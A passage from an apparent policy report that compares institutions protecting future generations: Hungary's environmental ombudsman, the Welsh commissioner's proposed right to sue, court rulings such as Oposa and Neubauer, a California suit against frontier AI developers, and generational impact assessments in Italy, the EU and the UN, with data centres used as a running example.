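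The commissioner's legal task was to protect the constitutional right to a healthy environment. Hungary's Constitutional Court had ruled that the state may not lower existing environmental protection unless it must do so to protect another fundamental right or constitutional value. This principle, known as non-regression, gave Fülöp a legal standard for judging a new law or a building permit.

### What the commissioner could do

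Parliament set out his powers in an amended version of the Hungarian Parliament's *Act LIX of 1993 on the Parliamentary Commissioner for Civil Rights* (1993):

- Anyone could complain to him about a public authority, usually after trying the ordinary administrative appeals. He could also open an investigation himself.
- He could ask anyone for information about matters affecting the environment and, during a case, inspect documents that contained business or state secrets. If someone refused, a Budapest court had to rule within eight days, with no appeal.
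- He could enter any site where an activity threatened irreversible damage, if he had no other way to get the facts.
- He gave opinions on draft laws and could examine local development plans.
- Anyone who received a recommendation from him had to reply to its substance within 30 days.
- He could call on a company that was illegally damaging the environment to stop, and ask a court for an order if its answer did not satisfy him.
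- He could make a higher authority re-examine a final official decision that he thought unlawful and seriously harmful. If it disagreed or missed a 30-day deadline, he could ask a court to review the decision.

Fülöp could ask an authority to suspend a decision or ask a judge to stop a polluter, but he could not do either himself. He told the interviewer Christina Asquith that his office lacked the powers of the executive branch. He could seek a court order only against illegal damage, so a factory that kept to a lawful permit could carry on even if it harmed future people. Gyula Bándi, who holds the successor post today, wrote that the first office could "even veto concrete measures" (Bándi, in *The Hungarian Ombudsman for Future Generations*), but the statute does not support this.

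### The first year's cases

According to the *Comprehensive Summary of the Report of the Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations* (2010), the office dealt with 422 complaints between the end of 2008 and the end of 2009, opened 271 investigations and finished 97 of them. It found breaches on 26 occasions. Land-use plans and noise caused the most complaints.

The office seldom went to court. It joined three administrative cases and one civil case, and started one case of its own. Jones and colleagues credit the commissioner with more than 200 substantive legal cases a year, but these were probably investigations. The civil case was about thick brown smoke from a metal works. A court banned the factory from operating, although the judgment was not yet final when Fülöp reported it.

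Fülöp estimated that authorities accepted his arguments and changed their decisions in about half of the cases. He was assessing his own work, and half of the 26 cases would be only 13 decisions. Even so, changing 13 decisions in its first year would give the new office a better record than most advisory bodies can document.

### The radar station above Pécs

The office's investigation of a military radar station planned for Tubes, a hill near Pécs, is the clearest example of what it could achieve. Local people had protested for years, and the dispute was already in the courts. Fülöp's office found that the site lay in the protection zone of the aquifer that supplied drinking water to Pécs, a city of 160,000 people. It concluded that the plan broke many of the rules for such zones.

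The Budapest Metropolitan Court ruled for the military. It held that a special law exempting defence projects from some construction rules also overrode the protection of water sources. An ordinary Hungarian ombudsman would have had to stay out of the case once it reached a court, but this rule did not bind the future generations commissioner in environmental matters. Fülöp asked the Supreme Court for an extraordinary review, and the court accepted his claim and annulled the construction licence.

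The military could still have applied for a new licence after the ruling, but the defence minister announced that the radar would not go on Tubes. Fülöp's claim and the judgment made the project much harder to continue, but the protests may also have influenced the minister.

Governments often speed up favoured projects through special laws that relax the ordinary rules, as the defence law did here. Fülöp could ask a higher court whether that law allowed the radar, while an adviser could only have pointed out that the radar threatened the city's water.

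### Draft laws, the budget and withheld papers

The commissioner had a weaker position on legislation. Ministries sometimes sent him drafts late or not at all. When the responsible ministry did not send him a new forestry bill, he took his objections to parliament's environment committee, whose members used them to draft amendments. The committee also unanimously supported his objections to a bill that let authorities excuse companies from pumping used thermal water back underground. President Sólyom vetoed the law, but parliament passed it anyway.

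Fülöp also reviewed the state budget, on the grounds that taxes and subsidies influence how people treat the environment. This was unusual, because institutions for future generations generally neglect tax. He asked the government to phase out subsidies for heavily polluting activities, lower taxes on work and vary sales tax between products. He also objected to a plan to end the tax-free allowance for income from rural tourism. The government ignored most of his recommendations.

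His right to information also had limits in practice. When he examined how the government was using its income from selling carbon emission rights, the minister in charge of the prime minister's office withheld documents despite repeated requests. The law allowed Fülöp to ask the Budapest court to order the minister to cooperate, but he did not report doing so. An ombudsman who needs ministers' cooperation in many other cases may be reluctant to take one to court.

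### The merger of 2012

Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party, newly in government, wrote a new constitution that took effect in the fourth year of Fülöp's term. *Act CXI of 2011 on the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights* replaced the separate ombudsmen with one chief commissioner, and the commissioners for future generations and for national minorities became deputies.

| Power | Before the merger | After the merger |
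|---|---|---|
| Investigate a complaint | Future generations commissioner | Chief commissioner. The deputy takes part and can propose investigations |
| Get documents from an unwilling company | A court could order cooperation | The chief can ask, and can criticise a refusal in a public report |
| Comment on draft laws | Future generations commissioner | Chief commissioner. The deputy can propose new laws |
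| Ask a court to stop illegal environmental damage | Future generations commissioner | Nobody in the office |
| Start a court review of an official decision | Future generations commissioner | Nobody in the office. The chief can join an environmental case that someone else has started |
| Petition the Constitutional Court | Future generations commissioner | Chief commissioner. The deputy can propose a petition |

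If the chief rejects a deputy's proposal for an investigation or a petition, the chief must explain why in the annual report to parliament, which may come months after the decision that worried the deputy. In exceptional cases that gravely affect many people's rights, the chief can still make an authority open proceedings against a company.

Jones and colleagues think Fülöp's interventions against government and private interests probably created pressure to weaken the office, whose budget also shrank. Bándi's explanation is that the constitution's drafters wanted a single ombudsman in place of several strong specialists. The merger also affected the minorities commissioner, so hostility to Fülöp cannot fully explain it. But parliament could have given the chief ombudsman all of Fülöp's powers, and it dropped the two that had let him start cases against polluters and against official decisions.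 That fits Jones and colleagues' explanation.

The new constitution also strengthened the post in one respect. It requires a deputy who defends the interests of future generations, so parliament cannot abolish the position with an ordinary law, the way Israel's parliament did. Article P obliges the state and everyone else to preserve natural resources and cultural objects for future generations.

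### What the deputy has done

Bándi became deputy in 2017, and parliament re-elected him in December 2022 for another six years (Office of the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights, *Dr. Gyula Bándi re-elected as Deputy-Commissioner for Future Generations*, 2022). He and the chief commissioner issue joint reports on complaints. He also publishes his own opinions and proposes laws, for example on fireworks and the burning of garden waste.

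Bándi's findings also contributed to a Constitutional Court ruling on climate change in June 2025. Other petitioners had challenged Hungary's legal target of cutting greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% between 1990 and 2030. The country had met the target by 2023, so the law required no further cuts for the rest of the decade. The court held that this was unfair to future generations and annulled the target from 30 June 2026. The court drew on scientific findings from Bándi, a ministry, the Academy of Sciences and the national parks, so his influence is hard to isolate.

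The ruling extended the principle of non-regression, so a law that stays the same can now become unconstitutional if science shows that it no longer gives enough protection. The court told parliament to pass a better law by the same date but could not force it to. In the first half of 2026, Bándi wrote in *Recent development/climate litigation* that the government had proposed nothing and that the only result would be the deletion of the old target.

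The deputy's dependence on the chief commissioner matters most when the deputy wants to bring a case. An ordinary constitutional complaint must come from someone the law directly affects, which rules out people not yet born, but the chief commissioner can challenge a law without meeting that requirement. Bándi twice asked the chief to challenge laws that put economic interests ahead of forests and nature, but he had not succeeded when the same account was written.

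The other deputy's case also shows how much control the chief has over a deputy's public statements. Népszava's *Az alapvető jogok biztosa tavaly még eltávolította a kirekesztésre figyelmeztető dokumentumokat* reports that in 2025 the office removed several statements by the deputy for national minorities from its website. One warned that a new law could let towns keep out Roma families. The chief commissioner, Imre Juhász, said the deputy had broken internal rules by issuing them. In 2026 Juhász conducted his own investigation and reached much the same conclusion about the law, after more than 200 local decrees had come into force.

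### After the 2026 election

Péter Magyar's Tisza party won the April 2026 election in a landslide and took office in May. His government has removed many Orbán-era officials, including the president (AP, 2026). The human rights group Magyar Helsinki Bizottság (2026) listed the chief ombudsman among the office-holders who could have challenged the previous government's laws but failed to act as a check on it.

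Juhász and Bándi were both still in office in late November, when Juhász finally sent two petitions to the Constitutional Court at Bándi's suggestion. Portfolio's *Két, még az Orbán-kormány ügyében hozott jogszabály miatt fordult Alkotmánybírósághoz az ombudsman* (2026) describes both. One challenges rules that allow widespread clear-cutting of forests. The other concerns a decree that gives oil and gas extraction priority in Natura 2000 areas (nature sites protected under EU law), even where extraction would significantly affect strictly protected species.

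Portfolio links the timing of the petitions to Juhász's arrival as chief and to the completion of the documents. But he was already chief in November 2025, a year before he filed the petitions. The government changed in between, which may have made it easier to challenge the previous government's laws. If so, the deputy's access to the court depends on politics as well as on the chief's legal judgment.

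The forest case also shows the harm that court delays can do. The clear-cutting rules began as an emergency decree in 2022. Opposition politicians challenged it, but the court went three years without ruling on the substance. Parliament then turned the decree into a statute, and the court closed the case because the decree no longer existed. The court has no deadline for the new petitions either.

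The deputy's powers appear unchanged since the election. In a constitutional amendment of 13 July, *Magyarország Alaptörvényének tizenhetedik módosítása* (Országgyűlés, 2026), parliament declared that it would write a new constitution after wide consultation. The new text could restore an independent commissioner, keep the deputy or drop the post.

### A data centre under an environmental mandate

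Suppose a company wanted to build a 300 MW data centre with its own gas turbines above a Hungarian town's aquifer, and the government gave it priority status. A commissioner with Fülöp's original powers would have begun with the local land-use plan. Fülöp thought nearly everything was decided at that stage, because the later licences followed almost automatically. The commissioner could then have examined the effects on drinking water, turbine exhaust, cooling-fan noise and any damage to protected habitats.

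Fülöp could also examine energy use. When he investigated a straw-fired power plant planned for the town of Szerencs, he criticised the environmental inspectorate for failing to analyse the plant's efficiency. A data centre's operator could not have withheld its electricity and water figures from him as business secrets.

The ombudsman could have challenged the priority status itself. Bándi reports that Hungarian governments have extensively used "investments of priority interests", which override local development rules and leave less time for environmental procedures. If a Hungarian law weakened environmental checks to speed up data centres, the ombudsman could ask the Constitutional Court to annul it under the principle of non-regression. Since the 2025 ruling, a petitioner could also argue that existing rules on water or emissions have become too weak for the number of data centres. This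 is a stronger power over policy outside AI law than either the Welsh or the Israeli commissioner had, and the chief commissioner still holds it.

A commissioner could also interpret "the environment" broadly. Fülöp investigated railway timetables, because closing lines puts more cars on the road, and criticised the risk assessment of genetically modified crops. By the same reasoning, he could have reviewed a tax holiday for data centres because of the electricity they would use.

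But every such argument depends on harm to the environment. If the company moved to a site with plenty of water, ran on new wind power and kept the noise down, the commissioner would have little to investigate, whether the servers forecast the weather or trained a frontier model. He could not ask how the developer tested the model for dangerous abilities, who would control it or how many people it might put out of work. The crops were different because farmers would grow them in open fields, where they could directly affect other species.

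The 2011 Act makes this limit even more explicit by defining "the interests of future generations" as the values in Article P. The chief commissioner protects all fundamental rights and could investigate a public authority whose AI system discriminated against people, but that work mainly serves people alive today. A lawyer might argue that an AI catastrophe would violate the constitutional right to health, and that the state must therefore take precautions against it. The argument would be new, and the deputy would first have to persuade the chief commissioner to make it.

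A wider mandate would not be enough without law for the courts to apply. Fülöp could win in court because Hungary had detailed rules on water, noise and land use, and constitutional case law on the environment going back to 1994. The mandate of Israel's commissioner covered science and technology, but a judge asked to protect future generations from a frontier model would have found far less law to apply. Wales would face the same difficulty under a 2026 proposal to let its commissioner go to court.

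## The 2026 proposal to let the Welsh commissioner go to court

In March 2026 a Senedd committee asked the next Welsh Government to consider letting the future generations commissioner challenge public bodies in court. The change would give the commissioner legal standing, which Hungary's ombudsman had until 2012. But judges have so far declined to enforce the 2015 Act, partly because they find its duties too vague, and a right to sue would not make those duties more precise.

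### The committee's inquiry

The Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee gathered evidence from May to December 2025. It received 59 written submissions, held five days of hearings and consulted nearly 350 members of the public. Few of them knew about the Act, but they liked its aims once someone explained it. Many complained that public bodies ignored their views on housing, the environment and local services.

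In its report, *Fit for the Future?*, the committee described opinion on enforcement as "fairly evenly split". It was referring to the people and organisations that gave evidence. A commissioner could end up suing many of them, so their views are a poor guide to opinion in Wales as a whole.

In recommendation 7, the committee said the next government should strengthen accountability under the Act and "consider" letting the commissioner bring legal challenges to decisions contrary to the Act's principles and goals. The campaign network Climate Cymru and the charity Race Equality First had suggested something similar. The committee summarised their idea as letting the commissioner sue only if the public body was taking no reasonable steps to put the matter right, a condition the recommendation leaves out.

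The committee also heard proposals for an ombudsman to rule on breaches and for a power to issue directives to public bodies. It preferred an "evolutionary approach" because it feared that much stronger powers would damage the commissioner's relationship with the bodies the commissioner advises. In the Senedd's *Landmark Future Generations Act failing to deliver the change it promised* (2026), the committee's chair, Jenny Rathbone, called for "real teeth". The recommendation itself is more cautious, and a government could satisfy the second half of it by considering the idea and rejecting it.

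### Promoter, champion or regulator

Marie Brousseau-Navarro, the deputy commissioner, told the committee that Wales has three types of commissioner. A promoter, such as the future generations commissioner, encourages and advises organisations as they put a law into practice. A champion, such as the children's commissioner, helps a particular group protect its rights, which a formal declaration usually sets out. A regulator, such as the Welsh language commissioner, can set legal standards and check that organisations meet them. Derek Walker, the current future generations commissioner, called promoters the weakest type.

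The champion model protects a group's interests by relying on rights the group already has. People not yet born have interests to protect, but no Welsh law gives them rights. The regulator model needs standards precise enough for someone to check, and the seven well-being goals are not that precise. Under Recommendation 7, the commissioner would combine models, acting as a promoter who could occasionally sue.

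### Whether the Act needs teeth

Some of the Act's critics are bound by it or represent organisations that are. The Welsh Local Government Association, which represents councils, complained that the Act provides no obvious way to test whether a decision advances the well-being goals and no consequences if it does not. Wales Environment Link, a network of environmental groups, thought advice had been right for the early years, when public bodies were learning their duties, but was no longer enough. According to the Pembrokeshire Herald, Mick Antoniw, a former Labour minister who sat on the committee, said the Act's weak enforcement had been a mistake "right from the beginning".

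On the other side, Jane Davidson, a former minister and one of the Act's original proponents, described it as a "constitutional framework" and opposed adding individual penalties. She wanted commissioners to make more use of section 20 reviews. Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, and Adrian Crompton, the Auditor General, also preferred to change how organisations work. The Welsh NHS Confederation and Sumina Azam of Public Health Wales were among those who favoured the present collaborative approach and feared that stricter enforcement would replace it with a concern for compliance.

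That fear is reasonable. Walker's staff depend on goodwill for most of their work, and a council that expects a lawsuit may show its draft plans to its lawyers instead of the commissioner. Cooperation has also produced some results. Fifty public bodies replied to Walker's 2025 recommendations, though most probably had no legal duty to. *Cymru Can* (Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, 2026), a briefing for the new government, reports that 22% of the recommendations have already been adopted. However, the office is judging its own success, and some of the changes it lists, such as signing a charter on involving communities in planning, take little effort from a public body.

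The health bodies also have an interest in avoiding lawsuits. A culture of compliance can develop without any threat from a court. Peter Davies, a former sustainable development commissioner, told the committee that some organisations still meet the Act's requirements through a separate process that does not shape their plans. Hungary's first ombudsman seldom used the power to sue, which suggests that such a power does not have to replace negotiation.

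Howe proposed a narrower power that would let a commissioner apply to a court when a public body failed to comply with the requirements of a section 20 review. This would not affect everyday advice, because the commissioner could go to court only after a formal investigation. A judge would also have a much clearer question to decide, since a court can easily establish whether a body handed over the relevant papers or published its response. But the Act lets a body reject a recommendation if it explains why, so unless the Senedd also changed that rule, Howe's power would mostly make bodies respond and would seldom change their policies.

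The outgoing Labour government did not want any change to enforcement. Jane Hutt, then the minister responsible for the Act, told the committee that ministers had made an "intentional policy choice" not to give people legally enforceable rights against public bodies. In a written answer published four days before the committee's report (Senedd, *WQ98173*, 2026), Hutt credited the commissioners' reviews with "system change". She also called their work a leading factor in the 2023 procurement duty, although the government had given Howe's review less credit when it introduced that duty.

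### Who would pay for a case

The commissioner's office receives about £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector that spends almost £30 billion, the economist Calvin Jones told the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee. The office used to build up reserves to pay for Section 20 reviews, which cost extra, but Walker told the committee that a change in accounting rules no longer allows this. The committee called the situation "unacceptable" and asked ministers to resolve it before the Senedd dissolved in April 2026. It is unclear whether they did. Walker has since opened his review of energy, but the funding problem could still limit how many reviews he can afford.

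Court cases are harder to budget for than reviews, because the loser normally has to pay much of the winner's legal bill. Ministers set the commissioner's budget, and they are also the most powerful of the public bodies a commissioner might sue. A commissioner with no reserves might have to ask ministers for the money to sue them. At a hearing covered by the Pembrokeshire Herald, one witness warned that a government that wants to "hobble the office will just not give it money".

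In recommendation 8, the committee asked for a quick solution to the reserves problem and a longer-term change under which the Senedd, not ministers, would appoint and fund the commissioner. It wanted the law in place by early 2029 so that the new rules would apply to whoever succeeds Walker, whose term ends in 2030. The committee presented this recommendation separately from the one on the right to sue, but that right would be much less useful without independent funding. Such funding would also protect section 20 reviews, so it would be useful even if the commissioner could not sue.

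### How the new government has responded

Plaid Cymru, which took office in May 2026, had promised in its manifesto to review the Act and work with the commissioner so that it "delivers meaningful, measurable change". One of the party's members had sat on the committee. The manifesto promise, as quoted in Walker's briefing, does not mention courts, funding or the appointment of the commissioner. The early commitments that Walker (2026) welcomed in *A Warning from the Future* were about food, renewable energy and nature.

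The government does not appear to have published a formal reply to the committee. The committee wanted a rapid review of the Act, with draft findings by June 2027 and any changes in force before the 2030 election, so ministers still have time to act on recommendation 7. In the July briefing, the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales said he would ask ministers for an updated response, by 1 November 2026, to his 2025 report, which also called for a review of the Act. It is not clear whether he has received it.

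Walker, the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, has not campaigned openly for a right to sue. When the committee's report came out, he said the Act needed "the legal strength required to deliver real change". He had earlier told the committee that any new enforcement mechanism should protect the Act's emphasis on shared responsibility rather than sanctions. He could support recommendation 7 and still hope to use the power rarely.

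### What a court could decide

Any person or group with a "sufficient interest" in a public decision can already ask for judicial review in Wales, and courts often accept local residents and campaign groups, so a shortage of people able to sue is not the main gap. A commissioner would bring expertise and evidence from section 20 reviews, and could challenge decisions that residents have little reason to contest, such as a business-rate discount whose cost falls in the 2050s. But the commissioner would still have to show that the public body had broken a legal duty.

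Most of the duties in the Act are procedural and govern how a body reaches a decision. A substantive duty would require a particular result, such as a limit on the water a data centre may use. The Act comes closest to this by requiring public bodies to set objectives that maximise their contribution to the well-being goals and to take all reasonable steps to meet those objectives, but each body writes its own. The goals can also conflict, since a data centre might make Wales more prosperous and its ecosystems less resilient, and the Act does not rank one goal above the other. If recommendation 7 allowed a judge to decide whether an approval was "contrary to" the goals, the judge would have to make the political choice that the Act leaves to elected councillors and ministers.

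Caer Smyth, a law lecturer at Cardiff University, thinks courts could still enforce parts of the Act. Stokes and Smyth (2024), in *Hope-Bearing Legislation?*, point to two provisions. Section 5(2) requires public bodies to take account of five "ways of working": long-term thinking, prevention, integration, collaboration and involvement of the people affected. Section 14(2) requires them to take account of guidance from the Welsh ministers. Judges routinely enforce such duties in other areas of law. If an official ignores something that a statute requires them to consider, the decision is unlawful, even though the official could have considered it and made the same decision. Smyth told the committee that the rules on environmental impact assessment work similarly and that courts have long accepted challenges under them.

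### The attempts so far

No one has yet won a case by relying on the Act. Stokes and Smyth cite three High Court judges, in two cases, who took the view that it cannot be enforced through judicial review. In one of those cases, a 2019 claim against Neath Port Talbot council, Mrs Justice Lambert reportedly called the Act's duty "deliberately vague, general and aspirational" and said it applied "to a class rather than individuals".

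She was describing what lawyers call a target duty, in which Parliament tells a public body to aim at something for the population as a whole without promising it to any one person. The judge reportedly cited a House of Lords decision about Barnet council, in which the Law Lords held that a council's general duty to look after children in need did not entitle a particular child to a home. By the same reasoning, a duty to improve the well-being of Wales does not entitle a particular resident to have a decision reversed.

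Recommendation 7 would answer half of this objection. A commissioner with a statutory right to sue would represent the whole class, so it would no longer matter that the duty is not owed to any individual. By granting this right, the Senedd would also signal that it expects courts to hear such cases. The duties would remain vague unless the Senedd rewrote them as well.

The 2019 remarks may carry less weight than they seem to. The judge reportedly found the point not "arguable", which is the test for permission to bring a judicial review, so she probably rejected it without a full hearing. Her description also fits the broad duty to carry out sustainable development much better than it fits the list in section 5(2). Lord Thomas, a former Lord Chief Justice of England and Wales, called the Act aspirational "as presently interpreted", which leaves open that a higher court could read it differently.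 But Food Sense Wales, which works on food policy, told the committee that attempts to use the Act against planning decisions on fast-food outlets had also failed.

### A challenge to a data centre

Suppose a Welsh council approves a 200 MW data centre that will run on gas turbines until it gets a grid connection. The officers' report covers traffic, noise and jobs in the first ten years, but nothing after that. A commissioner with the proposed power could consider several arguments for challenging the approval in court.

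| What the council did | Could a court overturn the approval? |
|---|---|
| Ignored the long-term effects | Possibly, if the court agrees with Smyth about section 5(2) |
| Ignored ministers' guidance on the Act | Possibly, under section 14(2), if the guidance covers data centres |
| Left the turbines' emissions out of the environmental assessment | Probably, but residents can already bring this case under ordinary environmental law |
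| Considered the long-term effects and gave them little weight | Probably not, because the council decides how much weight to give them |
| Did not ask who would control the AI models trained there | Probably not, because this is unlikely to count as a planning matter |

Guidance under section 14 could make a large difference. When Walker called for a pause on AI data centres, he also asked ministers to explain how the Act applies to these sites. If ministers did so in guidance that told councils to consider a site's energy use over its whole life, a commissioner could point to a specific instruction that a council had not followed. Without it, the commissioner would have to argue about what "long-term" means.

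If the commissioner won, the court would normally quash the permission and the council would have to decide again. The council could then add a section on long-term effects to its report and grant permission a second time. In 2024 the UK Supreme Court ruled against permission for oil wells in Surrey because the county council had not assessed the emissions from burning the oil. The council could still approve the wells after a proper assessment. A court must also usually refuse to quash a decision if it is highly likely that the outcome would have been much the same without the error, which is a serious obstacle to a challenge over a missing paragraph.

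A fresh decision can still be valuable. The public would see evidence the council did not consider the first time, and councillors might change their minds or attach conditions, such as a date by which the turbines must close. The delay would also give the developer a reason to offer changes. But the delay might drive a sound project to England, and the commissioner would share the blame.

A claimant has only six weeks to challenge a planning permission, and the last completed section 20 review took about a year, so the commissioner could not investigate first and sue afterwards. The commissioner would need to follow large applications from the start and object before the council voted. The new power would also not cover the UK government's decisions, such as those on grid priority.

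### Courts that acted without a commissioner

Judges in other countries have recognised the interests of future people when ordinary citizens brought the case. In *Oposa v. Factoran* (1993), a group of Filipino children, acting through their parents, asked the courts to order the environment secretary to cancel the country's logging licences. A trial judge dismissed the claim, but the Supreme Court of the Philippines revived it and held that the children could sue for themselves, for others of their generation and for generations to come. It based this ruling on the constitutional right to "a balanced and healthful ecology" and on each generation's responsibility to preserve it for the next.

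The judgment became famous for its ruling on standing, but it did not cancel any licences. The Supreme Court sent the case back for trial, where the children would have had to prove their claims and bring the logging companies into the case. They did not pursue it further. The ruling on future generations may not have been necessary, since the children were alive and had their own right to a healthy environment.

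Germany's Federal Constitutional Court took a different approach in *Neubauer* (2021). Young people, including the climate activist Luisa Neubauer, challenged a 2019 law that required Germany to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 55% from 1990 levels by 2030 but did not adequately set out what would happen afterwards. The court reasoned that the constitution obliges the state to protect the climate and so, eventually, to reach climate neutrality, and that only a limited amount of carbon dioxide can be emitted before then. It found that the law would let Germany use up most of its share by 2030, which would force later cuts so sudden that they would restrict almost every part of people's lives. The court concluded that Parliament was therefore already endangering the claimants' future freedom.

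The court gave parliament until the end of 2022 to set out the emissions path after 2030. Within months, parliament raised the 2030 target to 65% and brought forward the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045. The court said that people not yet born have no individual fundamental rights, and it upheld the complaint because the claimants themselves would live through the 2030s and 2040s. The German constitution gives the state a responsibility towards future generations, but individuals cannot enforce it directly.

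In both countries the claimants had a constitutional provision that judges could apply to the government's conduct, and they did not need a commissioner to sue for them. Wales has a commissioner but no constitutional right to a healthy environment, and judges there cannot strike down a law for leaving too much of a burden to later generations. A stronger legal duty would probably do more for future people in Welsh courts than letting the commissioner sue.

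The German reasoning could extend to some AI infrastructure. If a government approved so many gas-powered data centres that later emission cuts would have to be drastic, young people could argue that it was using up their share of the carbon budget. The argument depends on a measurable budget. There is no comparable figure for the risk that powerful AI causes a catastrophe or concentrates power, so a judge could not easily say when a government had allowed too much risk.

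### The California suit

On 12 November 2026, nonprofits including the consumer group Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced AI models, citing warnings from the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

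The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices. One of these, the Unfair Competition Law, lets a judge order a company to stop conduct that is unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. It was written to protect consumers and competitors, and a private claimant must have lost money or property because of the conduct. People not yet born cannot meet that test, but a nonprofit sometimes can, because the California Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation may count the resources it spent responding to the practice. The nonprofits' right to sue may therefore depend on their own spending, even though the danger they describe is to humanity as a whole.

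The suit goes further than a Welsh commissioner could under recommendation 7. It targets the companies and seeks a court order to stop the work itself, whereas the commissioner could challenge only a public body and would usually win no more than a new decision from that body. The suit is also much less certain to succeed, because a judge may well decide that legislators should choose whether to halt a whole industry, and because "unfair" is no more precise a standard than the Welsh well-being goals.

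## Assessment duties and declarations without an independent reviewer: Italy, the European Union and the United Nations

Italy, the European Union and the United Nations have all recently promised to take account of future generations, but none has appointed an independent official to check that it does. Italian ministries must assess their own proposals. The European Commission has a strategy and a set of indicators, and the UN has a declaration. These arrangements cost little and could cover far more policies than a small office could review, but they rely on people to report the drawbacks of policies those people want.

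### What the Italian law requires

Article 9 of Italy's constitution, which protects the environment, has mentioned future generations since 2022. In November 2025 the Italian parliament introduced a duty to carry out generational impact assessments, which cover effects on young people and future generations. Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Legge 10 novembre 2025, n. 167* (2025) describes the assessment as an "informational tool".

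The assessment is part of the regulatory impact analysis that ministries already write for their own proposals. It covers the government's legislative acts, including the bills it sends to parliament, and is compulsory when a measure has significant environmental or social effects on young people and future generations. The law does not define "significant", so a ministry must first judge for itself whether a proposal's effects are large enough to require an assessment.

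Picchi (2026), in *La qualità della normazione tra genere e generazioni*, points out several gaps. The duty does not apply to parliament, so it does not cover members' own bills and amendments. It also does not cover decree-laws, which are emergency measures that take effect at once and lapse unless parliament approves them within 60 days. Decree-laws may need the analysis most because governments prepare them in a hurry. The law does not mention economic effects, although many decisions that matter to later generations concern public finance or investment. It also does not require anyone to check afterwards whether an assessment was right, though it does require a later check of a measure's effects on women and men.

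These gaps matter for AI infrastructure, because an Italian government that wanted to attract data centres could choose among several kinds of measure.

| Measure | Would the ministry have to assess it? |
|---|---|
| A government bill that speeds up data centre permits | Yes, if the environmental or social effects are significant |
| The same rules in a decree-law | No |
| A government bill that gives data centres a 20-year tax credit | Only if the ministry accepts that the credit has significant social or environmental effects |
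| The same tax credit in the annual budget law | Probably not, because Italy's general rules on impact analysis appear to exempt budget laws |
| An amendment by a member of parliament that doubles the credit | No |
| A permit for one site, a contract for an AI model or a grid connection | No, because these are not legislation |

A government could therefore often avoid the assessment by putting the same policy into a different form. It might also do so for other reasons, such as the speed of a decree-law, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which reason mattered.

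The law is broader than Hungary's environmental mandate in that it covers "social" effects, which could include job losses or the concentration of power in a few AI companies. A ministry could ask what a data centre's computers will be used for, which Hungary's ombudsman had no clear basis for doing. But the ministry would have to choose to raise that question about its own proposal.

### Who checks the Italian assessments

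The law also created a national observatory to monitor the assessments. Presidenza del Consiglio dei ministri (2026), the prime minister's office, set out its membership and duties in a decree of 4 June. All 12 members come from ministries or government departments, which choose their own representatives. One represents the economy ministry, which would normally play a large part in drafting a tax credit. The head of the prime minister's legal department chairs the observatory, and the department houses and staffs it.

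The observatory can study methods, monitor the quality of assessments and make non-binding recommendations. It must report to the prime minister every year, but the decree does not require it to publish the report or send it to parliament. Ministries do not have to respond to its recommendations, whereas Welsh public bodies must respond to recommendations from a section 20 review.

A position close to the prime minister has advantages. Picchi notes that many ministries' work affects later generations, so a central body is better placed to set common methods. An official in the legal department may also see a draft long before an outside commissioner would. But the work needs statisticians, economists and demographers, while the observatory has no money of its own and its members are unpaid. Picchi cites a 2026 study, co-edited by the economist Enrico Giovannini, that recommends guaranteeing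 the responsible bodies' technical independence and giving them enough staff.

The law sets no penalty for a missing assessment. A court would probably not strike down a later law for that reason alone, because both laws have the same rank and parliament can depart from its own earlier rules. A challenger would need a constitutional argument. *La Verifica di Impatto Generazionale* examines whether breaching the duty could make a law unconstitutional under Article 9 or Article 81, which deals with public finances. Picchi expects a more indirect effect. Italy's Constitutional Court can review whether a law is reasonable, and a government that never studied the foreseeable effects may find its choice harder to defend.

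### Whether the Italian duty has begun to operate

The law took effect on 29 November 2025, according to the Dipartimento per le Politiche giovanili's *Dibattiti e riforme attuali*. The prime minister then had 60 days to organise the observatory and 180 days to issue criteria for the assessments. The decree organising the observatory came in June 2026, more than four months late. The criteria were due by 28 May 2026 but do not appear to have been issued. The June decree does not mention any, and at the end of July Picchi still described them as something the government had yet to produce.

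Ministries could write assessments without the criteria, but they would have no common method for deciding how many years to look ahead or which effects to count. It is unclear whether any ministry has completed an assessment under the new law. Italian regions and towns had already tried the method, successfully according to the Senato della Repubblica, the upper house of parliament.

### The European strategy

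The European Commission's *Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness* (2026), published on 5 March, is the EU's first on the subject. It covers topics from housing and pensions to sport, and its discussion of AI is mainly about opportunities, skills and access. The Commission wants "human-centred" AI, training for workers and digital help for older people, and it has asked its advisory group on ethics for recommendations on AI and "fair digital futures". The strategy also notes that a panel of citizens wanted boundaries on the use of AI. It does not discuss data centres or the possibility that very capable AI could permanently change the conditions of life.

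The Commission promises to keep applying its "youth check", which examines how the main proposals in its annual work programme might affect young people. Picchi argues that this treats the young as one group among others and does not assess how a law distributes benefits and burdens over time. A youth check on a law to promote data centres might usefully show that it creates training places for people in their twenties, but it would leave out the people who inherit the sites, the power stations and the public debt.

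Many national schemes have the same limitation. The strategy lists eight countries that assess the effects of new rules on young people or future generations, and five of the eight schemes are named after children or youth. Children are easier to study than people not yet born, because officials can ask them what they want and measure how they are doing. But they are a poor substitute for future generations when a policy's harms appear after they have grown old.

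The Commission's foresight tools cover a longer period. One of them, Futures Balance, uses AI to help officials compare a policy's long-term trade-offs. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, helped a UN office in Geneva develop it, and it was still a prototype in spring 2026. The Commission has promised to support the tool but has not promised to use it on any particular proposal.

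The strategy binds nobody outside the Commission, and the Commission's own commitments are political. The Commission "invites" the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, to consider effects across generations, and member states "are encouraged" to do the same. FRFG (2026), a German foundation that campaigns for the rights of future generations, welcomed the recognition that democracies need ways to account for long-term interests. But it wanted more detail on national constitutions that mention future generations, because the strategy leaves unclear how many there are and what they provide. The Good Lobby, a campaign group, complained more broadly in *Europe's first intergenerational fairness strategy falls short on action* (2026) that the strategy is not concrete enough. In October the Commission added a pledge that local and regional authorities can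 choose to sign, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches new pledge to address intergenerational fairness, future inequality* (2026).

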